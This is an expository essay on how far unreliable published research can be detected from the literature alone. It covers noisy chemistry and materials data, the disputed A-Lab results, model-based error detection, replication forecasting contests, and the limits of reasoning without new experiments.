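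Laboratories keep records of their failures. *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia et al., 2016) describes a model trained on old notebooks, including reactions that had never produced anything worth publishing. When the researchers tried its recommendations for making new crystals of one family, 89% succeeded, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. That comparison doesn't show how much the failed reactions contributed. *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* (Strieth-Kalthoff et al., 2022) came closer to showing this by deliberately introducing biases into reaction datasets, and concluded that negative examples were of the utmost importance. Someone reasoning only from the published literature has no access to the notebooks and cannot infer their contents from the published successes.

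The same literature is much better for predicting what a reaction will produce. Schwaller and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular Transformer*, trained a model on reactions from US patents to predict the main product, and it was right more than 90% of the time on a standard test. A model can learn how atoms rearrange from successful reactions alone, because each one is an example, but choosing the best conditions requires knowing how the alternatives performed.

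### Binding data from different laboratories

Drug researchers often measure a compound's IC₅₀, the concentration that halves a protein's activity. This value depends on the test as well as the compound. If the compound competes with the protein's natural partner, its IC₅₀ rises with the amount of that partner in the test. The IC₅₀ is twice the inhibition constant (Kᵢ), a measure of binding alone, when the partner fills half the protein's binding sites, and ten times Kᵢ when it fills 90%. Two careful laboratories can therefore report values that differ fivefold for the same compound.

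Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC₅₀ or Kᵢ Values from Different Sources*, measured how much laboratories' results disagree by finding compounds in ChEMBL that different laboratories had tested against the same protein. With minimal checks on whether the tests matched, about 65% of the pairs of values differed by more than 0.3 log units (a factor of two), and 27% by more than one log unit (a factor of ten). Combining only tests whose recorded details mostly agreed reduced these figures to 48% and 13%, but also made the datasets smaller. Kᵢ values should be easier to combine because they correct for the amount of the protein's natural binding partner, but they were about as noisy, which means much of the disagreement must have another source.

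Earlier work on ChEMBL was more reassuring, as IC₅₀ values scattered only 25% more than Kᵢ values, which suggested that mixing them added moderate noise. The two findings are compatible, since both kinds of measurement can be similarly noisy and the noise can still be large. Pooling databases does not necessarily help either, because databases copy from one another. In the early 2010s, for example, most values in BindingDB, another large collection, came from ChEMBL.

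### Why noise limits the accuracy a model can be shown to have

Models are tested against measurements, so measurement errors lower the score of even a perfect model. The differences that Landrum and Riniker found imply that a single, minimally checked IC₅₀ value has a typical error of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 log units. If the error is 0.5 and the compounds' true potencies have a standard deviation of 1 log unit, the measured values have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A model that predicts every true potency exactly explains only 1 of that 1.25, so its R² is 0.80.

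| Model's real error (log units) | Error against the measurements | R² against the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Halving the real error from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the apparent error by only 16%, and on a small test set chance could easily hide that difference. The limit on a model's score also depends on how much the compounds' potencies vary. In a drug project where every compound is a variant of one molecule, true potencies might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and a perfect model would score 0.50. If a model scores above the limit on pooled data, it has probably learned something about the sources, such as which laboratories tend to report high values.

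The limit applies to the accuracy that anyone can demonstrate, but the model itself may be more accurate. Random errors partly cancel when a model learns from many compounds, so its predictions can be more accurate than the individual measurements in its training data. Showing this requires less noisy test data. If four independent laboratories measured each test compound and their results were averaged, the noise would fall to 0.25 and a perfect model would score 0.94.

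### Adsorption measurements and crystal structures

Gas uptake is one of the most important properties of metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), which chemists make partly to capture gases. Park, Howe and Sholl (2017), in *How Reproducible Are Isotherm Measurements in Metal–Organic Frameworks?*, looked for repeated measurements of carbon dioxide uptake. Among thousands of known MOFs, only 15 had enough independent measurements to support firm conclusions, and about a fifth of the measurements for those were outliers. For almost every other MOF, a reader has only one or two published values and cannot tell whether they are outliers too.

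Published values also vary because different people can calculate different results from the same raw data. Analysts normally calculate a solid's surface area by fitting the BET equation to the amount of gas adsorbed over a pressure range they choose. Osterrieth and colleagues (2022), in *How Reproducible Are Surface Areas Calculated from the BET Equation?*, sent the same 18 sets of measurements to 61 laboratories and got back widely varying areas for each set. They also wrote software that chooses the range systematically. A reasoner confined to the literature could use it to recalculate published areas by the same method wherever a paper includes the raw adsorption data.

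Simulations of MOFs depend on published crystal structures, which can contain errors even when nobody fabricated them. X-rays barely detect hydrogen atoms, so they are often missing from the files. Solvent may remain in the pores, and software that removes it can also remove ions the crystal needs. A file with these errors can describe a chemically impossible material and still open normally. Manoj and colleagues cite recent audits that found high error rates in MOF databases that supposedly needed no further preparation. In one of these audits, *High Structural Error Rates in "Computation-Ready" MOF Databases* (2025), White and colleagues checked structures by calculating the electric charge each metal atom would need. If the hydrogen is missing from a hydroxide group attached to zinc, the zinc would need a charge of +3, which it does not take. In most of the databases they tested, more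 than 40% of the structures failed this check.

This check requires only the file and basic chemistry. It doesn't always show how to fix the fault, because the missing hydrogen may have several possible positions.

### Recipes for making materials

Computers can propose new inorganic materials much faster than anyone can make them, so researchers have reason to look for recipes in old papers. Between 2016 and 2019, Wenhao Sun took part in projects that used software to extract 31,782 recipes for heating mixed powders and 35,675 for reactions in solution. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights from text-mined literature recipes* (2025), Sun and David concluded that models trained on these data would have limited use for making new materials because the recipes were too few, too similar and too unreliable. A typical paper also gives only one temperature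 that worked, so a model can learn little from it about whether a temperature 100 degrees lower would also have worked.

Sun and David got more from the recipes in the collection that departed from normal practice. These led them and their colleagues to new hypotheses about how materials form. The hypotheses still needed testing, and later experiments confirmed them.

Few synthesis recipes have been independently confirmed. In *Does repeat synthesis in materials chemistry obey a power law?*, Agrawal, Han and colleagues (2020) traced later work on 130 metal-organic frameworks and found that a handful accounted for most of the repeat syntheses, while many had few or none. Chemists return to materials that are useful or easy to make, so the reliability of the popular recipes is a poor guide to that of the rest.

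Researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, combined text-mined recipes with new experiments. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 attempted new compounds in 17 days. Models trained on the literature had proposed the recipes for 35 of the 41. This looked like strong evidence that old recipes carry over to new materials.

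Leeman and colleagues (2024) disputed the A-Lab's claim to have discovered new materials in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The computer predictions had put each element in its own position in the crystal. In a furnace, similar metals often mix over the same positions, and the result may be an alloy that chemists already know. The diffraction patterns of the predicted material and the alloy can differ in only a few weak peaks, and the A-Lab's automated analysis was not reliable enough to tell them apart. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this mixed kind, and that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

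Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab work, accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The recipes often produced a crystalline product of roughly the intended composition, so there is still some evidence that recipes learned from the literature work. The dispute removes most of the evidence that they work for materials nobody has made, because making a known alloy is easier. Leeman and colleagues relied mainly on the published diffraction data and earlier reports of similar compounds, which would have been available to a reasoner without a laboratory.

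### Boiling points, and models that find old mistakes

Literature data are sufficient for some well-recorded properties. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, predicted boiling points at normal pressure with an average error of about 6 degrees, or 1.3%. *GRAPPA* (2025) predicts boiling points well after training on vapour pressures, because a liquid boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure around it. Chemists have measured such properties under standard conditions for a century, and similar molecules tend to have similar values. *Clapeyron Neural Networks for Single-Species Vapor-Liquid Equilibria* (2026) took 102,121 measurements from a NIST collection and removed only ten as outliers, all at least ten times too large or too small, so smaller errors would have remained.

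A model this accurate can help to find those smaller errors. If its predictions are usually within 10 degrees of the recorded value and one entry is 60 degrees out, that entry is worth checking. Qu and colleagues found that their model reliably identified errors in its own training data. In *Predicting physical properties of alkanes with neural networks* (2019), researchers flagged entries more than two standard errors from the expected value, then checked them against a separate regularity, that the flash points of hydrocarbons rise linearly with their boiling points. The second check is needed because removing the entries a model got wrong makes any model look more accurate.

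In 2026 an AI model led Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, to errors in a standard reference database more than 75 years old, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Pios was using the model to predict boiling points, and its results kept disagreeing with the database. He assumed the model was wrong until he checked the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. The model also exposed a typing error in an older paper, and inaccurate measurements from century-old studies that modern reference works had carried over. The case shows that a model can find such errors, but not how common they are, because Qazinform doesn't report how many entries were wrong.

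Errors in chemical reference data do not seem to be rare. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites* compared three major references on 73 common chemicals and found that they disagreed on the boiling points of more than half, by enough to affect engineering calculations. Zhang, Evans and Yang (2011), in *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements*, used neural networks to find suspect entries in handbooks and checked them against the original sources.

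A model's prediction can also disagree with a database entry because the entry records something new. In the 2026 paper *Systematic Error Detection in the Database of Liquid Crystals*, human experts therefore examined the anomalies that a model found in LiqCryst, a database of materials that flow like liquids but keep some of the order of crystals. If Sun and David had automatically deleted every anomaly, they would have lost the recipes that led to their new hypotheses.

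The method also fails if most of the data share the same mistake, since the model will learn the mistake and flag the correct values. Manoj and colleagues argue that only physical laws, or a record of each value's origin, can then separate the error from the truth. They tested the use of physical laws on measurements of two crystals whose electrical, mechanical and optical properties must satisfy known equations. They planted ten realistic errors, one at a time, and checking against the equations caught eight. Tracing values to their origin worked for Pios, and a program with access to every paper could do the same for whole databases. If the original measurement was inaccurate, though, tracing shows only where the number came from, and the right value has to come from a better published measurement.

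## Predicting from the paper alone whether a finding will replicate

Rerunning code, looking up a cell line and tracing a number to its source all require a record beyond the claim itself. Without such a record, a reasoner limited to the literature can only estimate how likely a finding is to replicate. Researchers have tested how well people and machines make these estimates, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences.

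### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster gives each claim a probability of replicating. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims for which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. Accuracy counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%, so researchers also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a claim that replicates and 0 for one that fails to replicate. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

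Suppose a forecaster gives five claims an 80% chance of replicating and another five a 20% chance. Three of the first five replicate, as does one of the second five. The forecaster's accuracy is 70% and the Brier score is 0.22, which splits into three parts.

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How hard the set is to predict, given that 40% replicated | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
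| Resolution | How far each group's replication rate lies from 40% | Average of (0.6 − 0.4)² and (0.2 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Calibration error | How far the stated probabilities lie from the observed rates | Average of (0.8 − 0.6)² and (0.2 − 0.2)² | 0.02 |

The Brier score is the uncertainty minus the resolution plus the calibration error. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the calibration error would be zero and the score would be 0.20. With forecasts of 100% and 0%, the accuracy would still be 70%, but the score would be 0.30, which is worse than a forecaster who knew nothing would get.

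Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen replicated claim got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not replicate, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the forecaster in the example gets 0.71.

Brier scores are hard to compare across literatures because they depend partly on how often findings replicate. In the Brazilian project, 27% of the experiments succeeded on at least half of the measures. A forecaster who gave each experiment a 27% chance would score just under 0.20 without distinguishing between them.

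### How well people predict replications

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay one dollar if a replication succeeds. A trader who thinks the chance is 85% expects to profit by buying at 70 cents, and buying pushes the price up. The final price serves as the group's forecast. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the markets from four replication projects covering 103 findings, and the prices predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly.

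Two teams in SCORE, the programme behind the replications by Tyner and colleagues, tried to predict from papers alone whether thousands of claims would replicate. One ran prediction markets and paid surveys. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the team's aim as rating over 6,000 claims by their chance of replicating in a high-power test. The other team, repliCATS, had participants in structured groups judge a claim, discuss it and judge it again, then combined their judgements mathematically. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, it did this for 4,000 claims and calculated the group forecasts in 38 ways.

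*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the two teams. The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but the comparison uses only 37 replications. The median AUC was 0.76 for both teams, and the median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The Center for Open Science quotes higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but these come from the best-performing metric for each method, and choosing that metric after the outcomes are known makes a method look better than it is. In the preprint, accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for the markets and from 59% to 78% for the groups, depending on the metric. With 37 outcomes, an observed accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%.

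Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) reports that beginners and more experienced participants did not differ significantly in accuracy when judging 100 claims from quickly produced research, and that the two groups' judgements correlated at 0.48. Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) describes a study in which 233 people without a PhD in psychology judged 27 high-profile findings. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was.

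Forecasts in biology have a worse record, though a very short one. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers about the first six studies in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would be statistically significant, but none of the five with results at the time was. A 75% forecast for a replication that fails has a Brier score of 0.56, where lower is better and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Five studies are too few to show whether the researchers could rank findings by how likely they were to replicate, but the results suggest that they trusted their literature too much. Psychologists may have stopped doing so after a decade of well-publicised failures.

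### The cues that carry information

The p-value is useful because it shows how narrowly a result reached significance. If a study's estimate is exactly right, a replication with the same sample size has a 50% chance of being significant when the original p-value was 0.05, and about an 80% chance when it was 0.005. Real chances are lower because published effects tend to be inflated, but a smaller p-value still suggests that a result is more likely to replicate, if the researchers did not search for that p-value. Gordon and colleagues found that original p-values were significantly related to replication outcomes.

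Altmejd and colleagues (2019) found that sample size, effect size, and whether the claim concerned a simple effect or an interaction, such as a treatment working better for women than for men, helped predict whether a finding would replicate. An interaction compares two effects, each measured in half of the sample, so its standard error is twice as large as the simple effect's. Detecting an interaction as large as the simple effect therefore takes about four times as many people, and few studies are that big.

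A finding's plausibility also helps predict whether it will replicate, since the lay readers did better than chance before they knew anything about the evidence. But the findings were well known, and some of the readers may have already heard the replication results.

Other checks on a paper are poor substitutes for these cues. The Center for Open Science reports that Abatayo and colleagues combined the evidence across SCORE and found that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. A paper whose code reruns perfectly is therefore not much more likely to replicate.

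### Machine forecasts up to SCORE

Early machine forecasts seemed about as good as human ones. Altmejd and colleagues trained statistical models on four replication projects in psychology and economics. The models were right 70% of the time on data held back from training, and on 15 (71%) of the 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* that Camerer and colleagues had repeated. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the wording of papers and reported that it did about as well as prediction markets. But both studies had few replication outcomes to train on, and 21 experiments is a small test.

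*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of three larger attempts funded by SCORE. Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, replaced human traders with trained software agents. The other two were MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, and A+, from TwoSix Technologies. Between them, the systems used features of the paper, networks of linked facts and the structure of the paper's arguments. Their forecasts matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

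One likely reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict expert assessments, because there were few replication outcomes to learn from. If a machine's scores correlate at 0.5 with the experts' and the experts' correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes, the machine's scores will correlate at about 0.25 with the outcomes, unless they reflect something the experts missed. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told the New York Times that machine prediction was "still not that impressive", though he thought it might have some merit (Zimmer, 2026).

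Some of the same researchers have since let people and software agents trade in one market. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) argue that each approach has limitations. The evidence for combining them is thin. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, points out that the test used 30 claims, five from each field, which is too few to distinguish differences between fields from noise. The reviewer also found no code for the market or the agents, so nobody else can reproduce the results.

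### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025 to see whether newer automated methods could do better. Teams could use any method, including language models, and submit up to three sets of forecasts. They began with 300 curated replication outcomes for training and could read the original papers.

For each claim they had to forecast, teams received details of the article, the text of the claim and some statistics where available. One claim was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. The paper gave the p-value only as below 0.05, but the Center for Open Science supplied an exact value of 0.006 and a standardised effect size. For another claim, about how unemployment affects attitudes to the EU, teams had no effect size and knew only that p was below 0.001.

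| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts due | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of the outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth against bottom-rated fifth | 4 points apart | 78% against 33% | 61% against 29% |

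In Round 1, every team beat random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average, but none beat a forecast of 50% for every claim. The teams' probabilities were almost unrelated to the outcomes, since about half of the claims replicated at every level of confidence.

The organisers then released the Round 1 outcomes for training, and seven new teams joined. In Round 2, each team's best set of forecasts beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. It rates the top models as level with or ahead of earlier efforts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison. Claims with higher forecasts replicated more often, but the lowest forecasts were too low and the highest too high.

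Round 3 was a harder test because the claims came from a different project. The top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims contributed about 0.020 to resolution in Round 2 and about 0.010 in Round 3, so by this rough measure half the benefit disappeared. The Center for Open Science describes the separation between top-rated and bottom-rated claims as nearly as large as in Round 2, but resolution falls faster than separation because it depends on squared distances from the overall replication rate.

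Calibration also got worse, and the organisers think this may explain more of the decline. Teams had learned from two sets of claims, more than half of which replicated, so their forecasts may have been about ten percentage points too high on average. An error of that size adds about 0.01 to a Brier score, which is enough to cancel a small advantage over 0.25 but not to explain why some teams scored much worse. Those teams were probably overconfident about individual claims.

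These results slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because the organisers compared each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known. They also pooled the teams' ratings, so a claim that most teams rated highly counts many times in the top fifth. A fifth of 41 claims is only about eight, so two or three unusual outcomes could change the Round 3 percentages substantially. The organisers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few claims and have promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026.

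Even in Round 2, the forecasts were of little help for most claims. If 78% of the top fifth and 33% of the bottom fifth replicated, then the remaining three-fifths must have replicated about 55% of the time, the same as the whole set. A reasoner could use such forecasts to identify a minority of safer findings and a minority of riskier ones. In its report on Round 2, the Center for Open Science set Brier scores consistently below 0.20 as the target for automated forecasts to become a viable way to evaluate research. If about half of all claims replicated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could meet that target by splitting them into two halves with replication rates of 73% and 27%.

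### Outcomes that a model has already read

Many replication results are well known and may appear in a language model's training data. A test on such findings measures memory as well as judgement. The Challenge avoided the most direct form of this problem, because the SCORE outcomes in the first two rounds were not public when teams made their forecasts, and the Round 3 replications came from a project that was still under way.

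Round 2 may have had a subtler leak. SCORE tested several claims from some papers, so if the organisers put claims from one paper in different rounds, a team could have learned from the Round 1 outcome that the paper was weak. That would help explain why scores improved so much once the Round 1 outcomes were available, and why some of the improvement did not carry over to Round 3. Better methods and a larger set of relevant training outcomes are equally good explanations.

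Small tests on known findings are much weaker evidence. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models answer as if they were participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated, and checked whether the answers supported the original findings. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that are found. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached 77%, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 67%. If F1 here counts replicated studies as the target, answering "it will replicate" every time would score 78%.

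Holtdirk and colleagues found no sign that Claude remembered the published effect sizes of SCORE studies, but a forecaster that has read that a finding is controversial could use that to predict whether it will replicate, even without remembering the effect size.

A reasoner that is allowed to read everything can fairly use its memory of a failed replication, because the failure is part of the literature. But such memories can make an evaluation overstate how well a model predicts replication. A model that is right 80% of the time on famous findings may do no better than chance on findings that nobody has repeated or discussed, where a forecast would be most useful.

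### Transfer to other fields

Round 3 moved from SCORE's mix of social sciences to health behaviour, a small change of subject, and the forecasts still lost about half of their resolution. No comparable test exists for laboratory biology. Machines would also have much less data to learn from there, since the cancer project finished experiments from 23 papers and the Brazilian project produced usable results for 45 experiments, compared with several hundred outcomes for the Challenge.

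The cues may not carry over either. Effect size probably does, since larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects in both SCORE and the cancer project. But a forecaster cannot tell from a p-value whether an antibody binds the right protein. A difference in the overall replication rate also adds error. If a model whose forecasts average 55% were applied to experiments of which 27% replicate, the mismatch alone would add about 0.08 to its Brier score. If somebody has repeated a sample of the field's experiments, this error is easy to fix by shifting all the forecasts down. Without such a sample, the reasoner must guess the rate.

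### Writing for the predictor and validating by prestige

A predictor that works on today's papers may stop working once authors know which features raise its scores. An honest researcher who wants a larger sample has to recruit more people, which makes the finding more reliable. But if a model like that of Yang, Youyou and Uzzi gives higher scores to a certain style, authors can ask a chatbot to rewrite their papers in that style without changing any results. Paper mills can also invent large samples and tiny p-values with no extra work.

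The Challenge requires teams to publish their forecasts and describe their methods in detail, so others can check the work, but authors can also learn what to imitate. Three journals keep a detector for paper-mill papers secret, which protects it for longer but prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. A reasoner confined to the literature is less exposed to such imitation when it judges older papers, because their authors could not have written for a predictor that did not yet exist.

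Replication outcomes are scarce, so developers may validate a tool in an easier way, for example by checking whether it gives higher scores to papers in prestigious journals. This only tests whether the tool recognises prestige, which is a poor guide to replication. Bayer's success in reproducing published findings was not significantly related to the journal's impact factor, and most of the positive effects in the cancer project, which came largely from leading journals, did not replicate. Expert opinion is a better test, since experts predict replications to some extent, but SCORE's three systems gave judgments similar to the experts' and still failed to predict the outcomes.

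### Predicting the result of an experiment

A reasoner could read only the design of a study, predict what it should find, and compare that prediction with the published result. A large mismatch would be a reason to doubt the result, but only if the predictions are good.

Language models seem able to predict the results of survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would in 70 preregistered experiments. They inferred each effect by comparing the simulated answers under different conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, equalling or beating human forecasters. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and reports that many of the studies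 appeared only after GPT-4's training data ended, which is evidence that the model was not simply recalling results.

Economics experiments are usually harder to simulate than experiments that only change text on a screen, because they change people's lives. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised, and scored the forecasts against results released after the models' training data ended. On 862 forecasts from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect of the other papers. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so about that often, and they were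 wider for effects that were harder to predict.

Some results may still have leaked by circulating before the official release. Vivalt excluded papers with earlier public findings and prompted the models to report any results they recalled. The models recalled no results for papers in the sample but some for the excluded papers, so the screening probably reduced leakage.

After Vivalt subtracted the noise in the published estimates, Astra's typical error was about 0.12 standard deviations, while the effects were typically about 0.20. Such forecasts are too rough to show whether a small effect exists, but they could reveal exaggerated ones. The median original effect in SCORE, a correlation of 0.25, equals a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, and the median replication effect about 0.2. If forecasts for SCORE's studies were as accurate as those for Vivalt's sample, they would reveal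 many of the inflated effects. Nobody has shown that they would be, and Vivalt's sample contains few of the laboratory studies in which SCORE found the largest declines.

Predictions in the natural sciences are much worse. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions, half in biology and the rest in physics and chemistry. Each question describes an experimental set-up and asks for the outcome. Fifteen models without web search got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each had one right answer, guessing on those alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%.

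The human experts knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they said they were. But when Sehwag and colleagues sorted the questions by the experts' ratings, the models did better on the ones the experts considered predictable. The questions therefore contained information about how predictable the outcomes were, but the models could not use it to judge their own predictions.

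Giving the models background facts selected by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average, even when many of those facts were already part of the models' knowledge. Background that the models generated usually lowered it. This suggests that the models could not reliably identify the relevant facts, a skill that matters for a reasoner with access to the whole literature.

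Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score, 25%, in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard on Scale AI's *SciPredict* page. Models released since then may do better, and Vivalt found that more capable models tended to forecast economic effects more accurately. But SciPredict scores each prediction against a single published result. If a third of the biology results would not replicate, a model that always predicted what a careful replication would find would still get many of those questions wrong.

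## Whether better reasoning could make up for unreliable papers

In the social sciences, forecasts made from papers alone do somewhat better than chance but give most claims close to even odds. A more capable AI system might forecast better. The argument that even a very capable system would soon reach a limit has four premises.

1. A large share of published findings would fail if someone repeated the work.
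2. Papers and existing data do not show which findings would fail.
3. The conclusions people want, such as which protein a drug should block, depend on so many of these findings that the errors do not cancel out.
4. Only new observations can settle which findings are sound.

If all four were true of all research, extra intelligence would add little without extra experiments. But each is true of only some research.

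### Findings that many people use

Replication projects measure how often sampled findings fail, but a discovery may depend mainly on findings that thousands of laboratories use every day, and these are probably more reliable. If CRISPR did not cut DNA where it was supposed to, laboratories trying to edit genes would have noticed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guesses in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that about one major discovery a year, usually a broad tool or technique such as CRISPR or genome sequencing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. If he is right, the failure rate of ordinary papers matters less than it seems.

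Heavy use of a finding is good evidence that it is true only when those uses would fail if it were false. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being true, and an experiment that relies on it works 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. Three independent successes raise the probability that it is true to about 98%. But if the experiment would work just as often with a false finding, the probability stays at 50% after any number of successes. The MELK inhibitor killed cancer cells whether or not they needed MELK, and MDA-MB-435 cells spread in mice however they were labelled. A careful reader can often work out from a paper whether later uses would have exposed a mistake, but a citation count does not show this.

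### What existing records can settle

Existing records can settle some cases. Reanalysis exposed the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, and a database search revealed that a supposed lung cancer cell line came from the liver. Chauhan (2026) writes in *Dead Science Walking*, a paper about unreliable research, that Amgen reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies. The company reproduced six, or 11%, and anyone who compares the sources can correct the number.

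Forecasting has also improved, though not enough to sort most claims. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, forecasts centred on about 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and nearly 0.6 for claims that succeeded, and most of the forecasts for the two groups overlapped. The premise is therefore too strong in general, since readers can identify some bad findings from papers and data and adjust the odds for others. It is closest to true when the fault was in materials that nobody tested, such as a flask or a batch of antibody.

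### When errors cancel

Several lines of evidence strengthen a claim only if they have different faults. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this, in which each study's estimate is the sum of the true effect, a bias shared by all studies of the question, and the study's own error.

Suppose the true effect is 0.10, all the studies share a bias of 0.15, and each study's own error has a standard deviation of 0.30. Averaging nine independent studies reduces the chance error to about 0.10, and averaging 900 reduces it to about 0.01. But the average settles at 0.25, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias.

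Missing null results distort estimates of small effects far more than estimates of large ones. In Bao and colleagues' model, suppressing null results removes part of the lower half of the spread of estimates. Suppose, for example, that estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20 and journals publish none that fall below zero. Published estimates of an effect that does not exist then average 0.16 and look less scattered than they should. Published estimates of a true effect of 0.60 still average 0.60, because almost none fall below zero.

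A reader can therefore rely more on conclusions that depend only on large effects, provided the estimates come from adequate samples. This protects against selective publication but not against faulty materials, which can also produce large effects, as the MELK inhibitor did in cancer cells.

### Whether settling a question always takes a new experiment

Some disputes are about how to explain observations that everyone already accepts. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), give the example of the Earth-centred model of the universe, which predicted the motions of the planets about as accurately as the Sun-centred one. They say the Sun-centred model won because it explained the motions much more simply. So a reasoner may be able to find a better theory with the data it has. New observations also played a part, since Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has phases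 the Earth-centred model could not produce.

In mathematics, a reasoner can settle a question by proof. Chauhan expects successes to be overstated much less in parts of mathematics, formal methods and engineering testing than in psychology or drug research.

Other questions could be answered with observations that somebody has already made but not published. Bao and colleagues note that much of what scientists have ruled out exists only in failed experiments, rejected grant applications and abandoned notebooks. A reasoner limited to published work cannot use these records, but opening a notebook takes far less work than repeating the experiment. *Scaling Science* (2026) argues that laboratories should keep records of anomalies and negative trials with no immediate use, because later evidence may give them a new meaning.

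### Being misled and being uninformed

A reasoner that takes papers at face value will be misled. If it knows how often findings turn out to be wrong, it can avoid this by giving each claim a realistic probability. But if the true and false claims look alike, it still cannot tell which to use.

Suppose half of the published targets for a type of drug are valid. Developing a drug costs $20 million and brings in $30 million if the target is valid and nothing if it isn't. A $1 million experiment shows whether a target is valid.

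| Reasoner | Probability given to each target | Decision | Average result per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the papers | 95% | Develops the drug at once | Loses $5 million |
| Knows the failure rate, cannot experiment | 50% | Does nothing | $0 |
| Knows the failure rate, can experiment | 50% | Tests first, then develops the drug if the target is valid | Gains $4 million |

Knowing the failure rate saves $5 million per target, and learning that rate takes no new laboratory work if someone has already repeated a sample of similar findings. Saving the remaining $4 million requires the experiment. The Brier scores show the same pattern, at 0.45 for the trusting reasoner and 0.25 for the other two before any experiment.

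Chauhan uses the "null result gap" to measure how far the literature would mislead a trusting reader. The gap is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan argues that AI systems widen the gap when they search for papers, summarise them and judge the results, and multiplies three factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 to estimate that the gap grows 2.18-fold. Nobody has measured these factors in a working system, and Chauhan presents them as first estimates. A system could also correct for a known gap, but it would apply the same correction to every claim.

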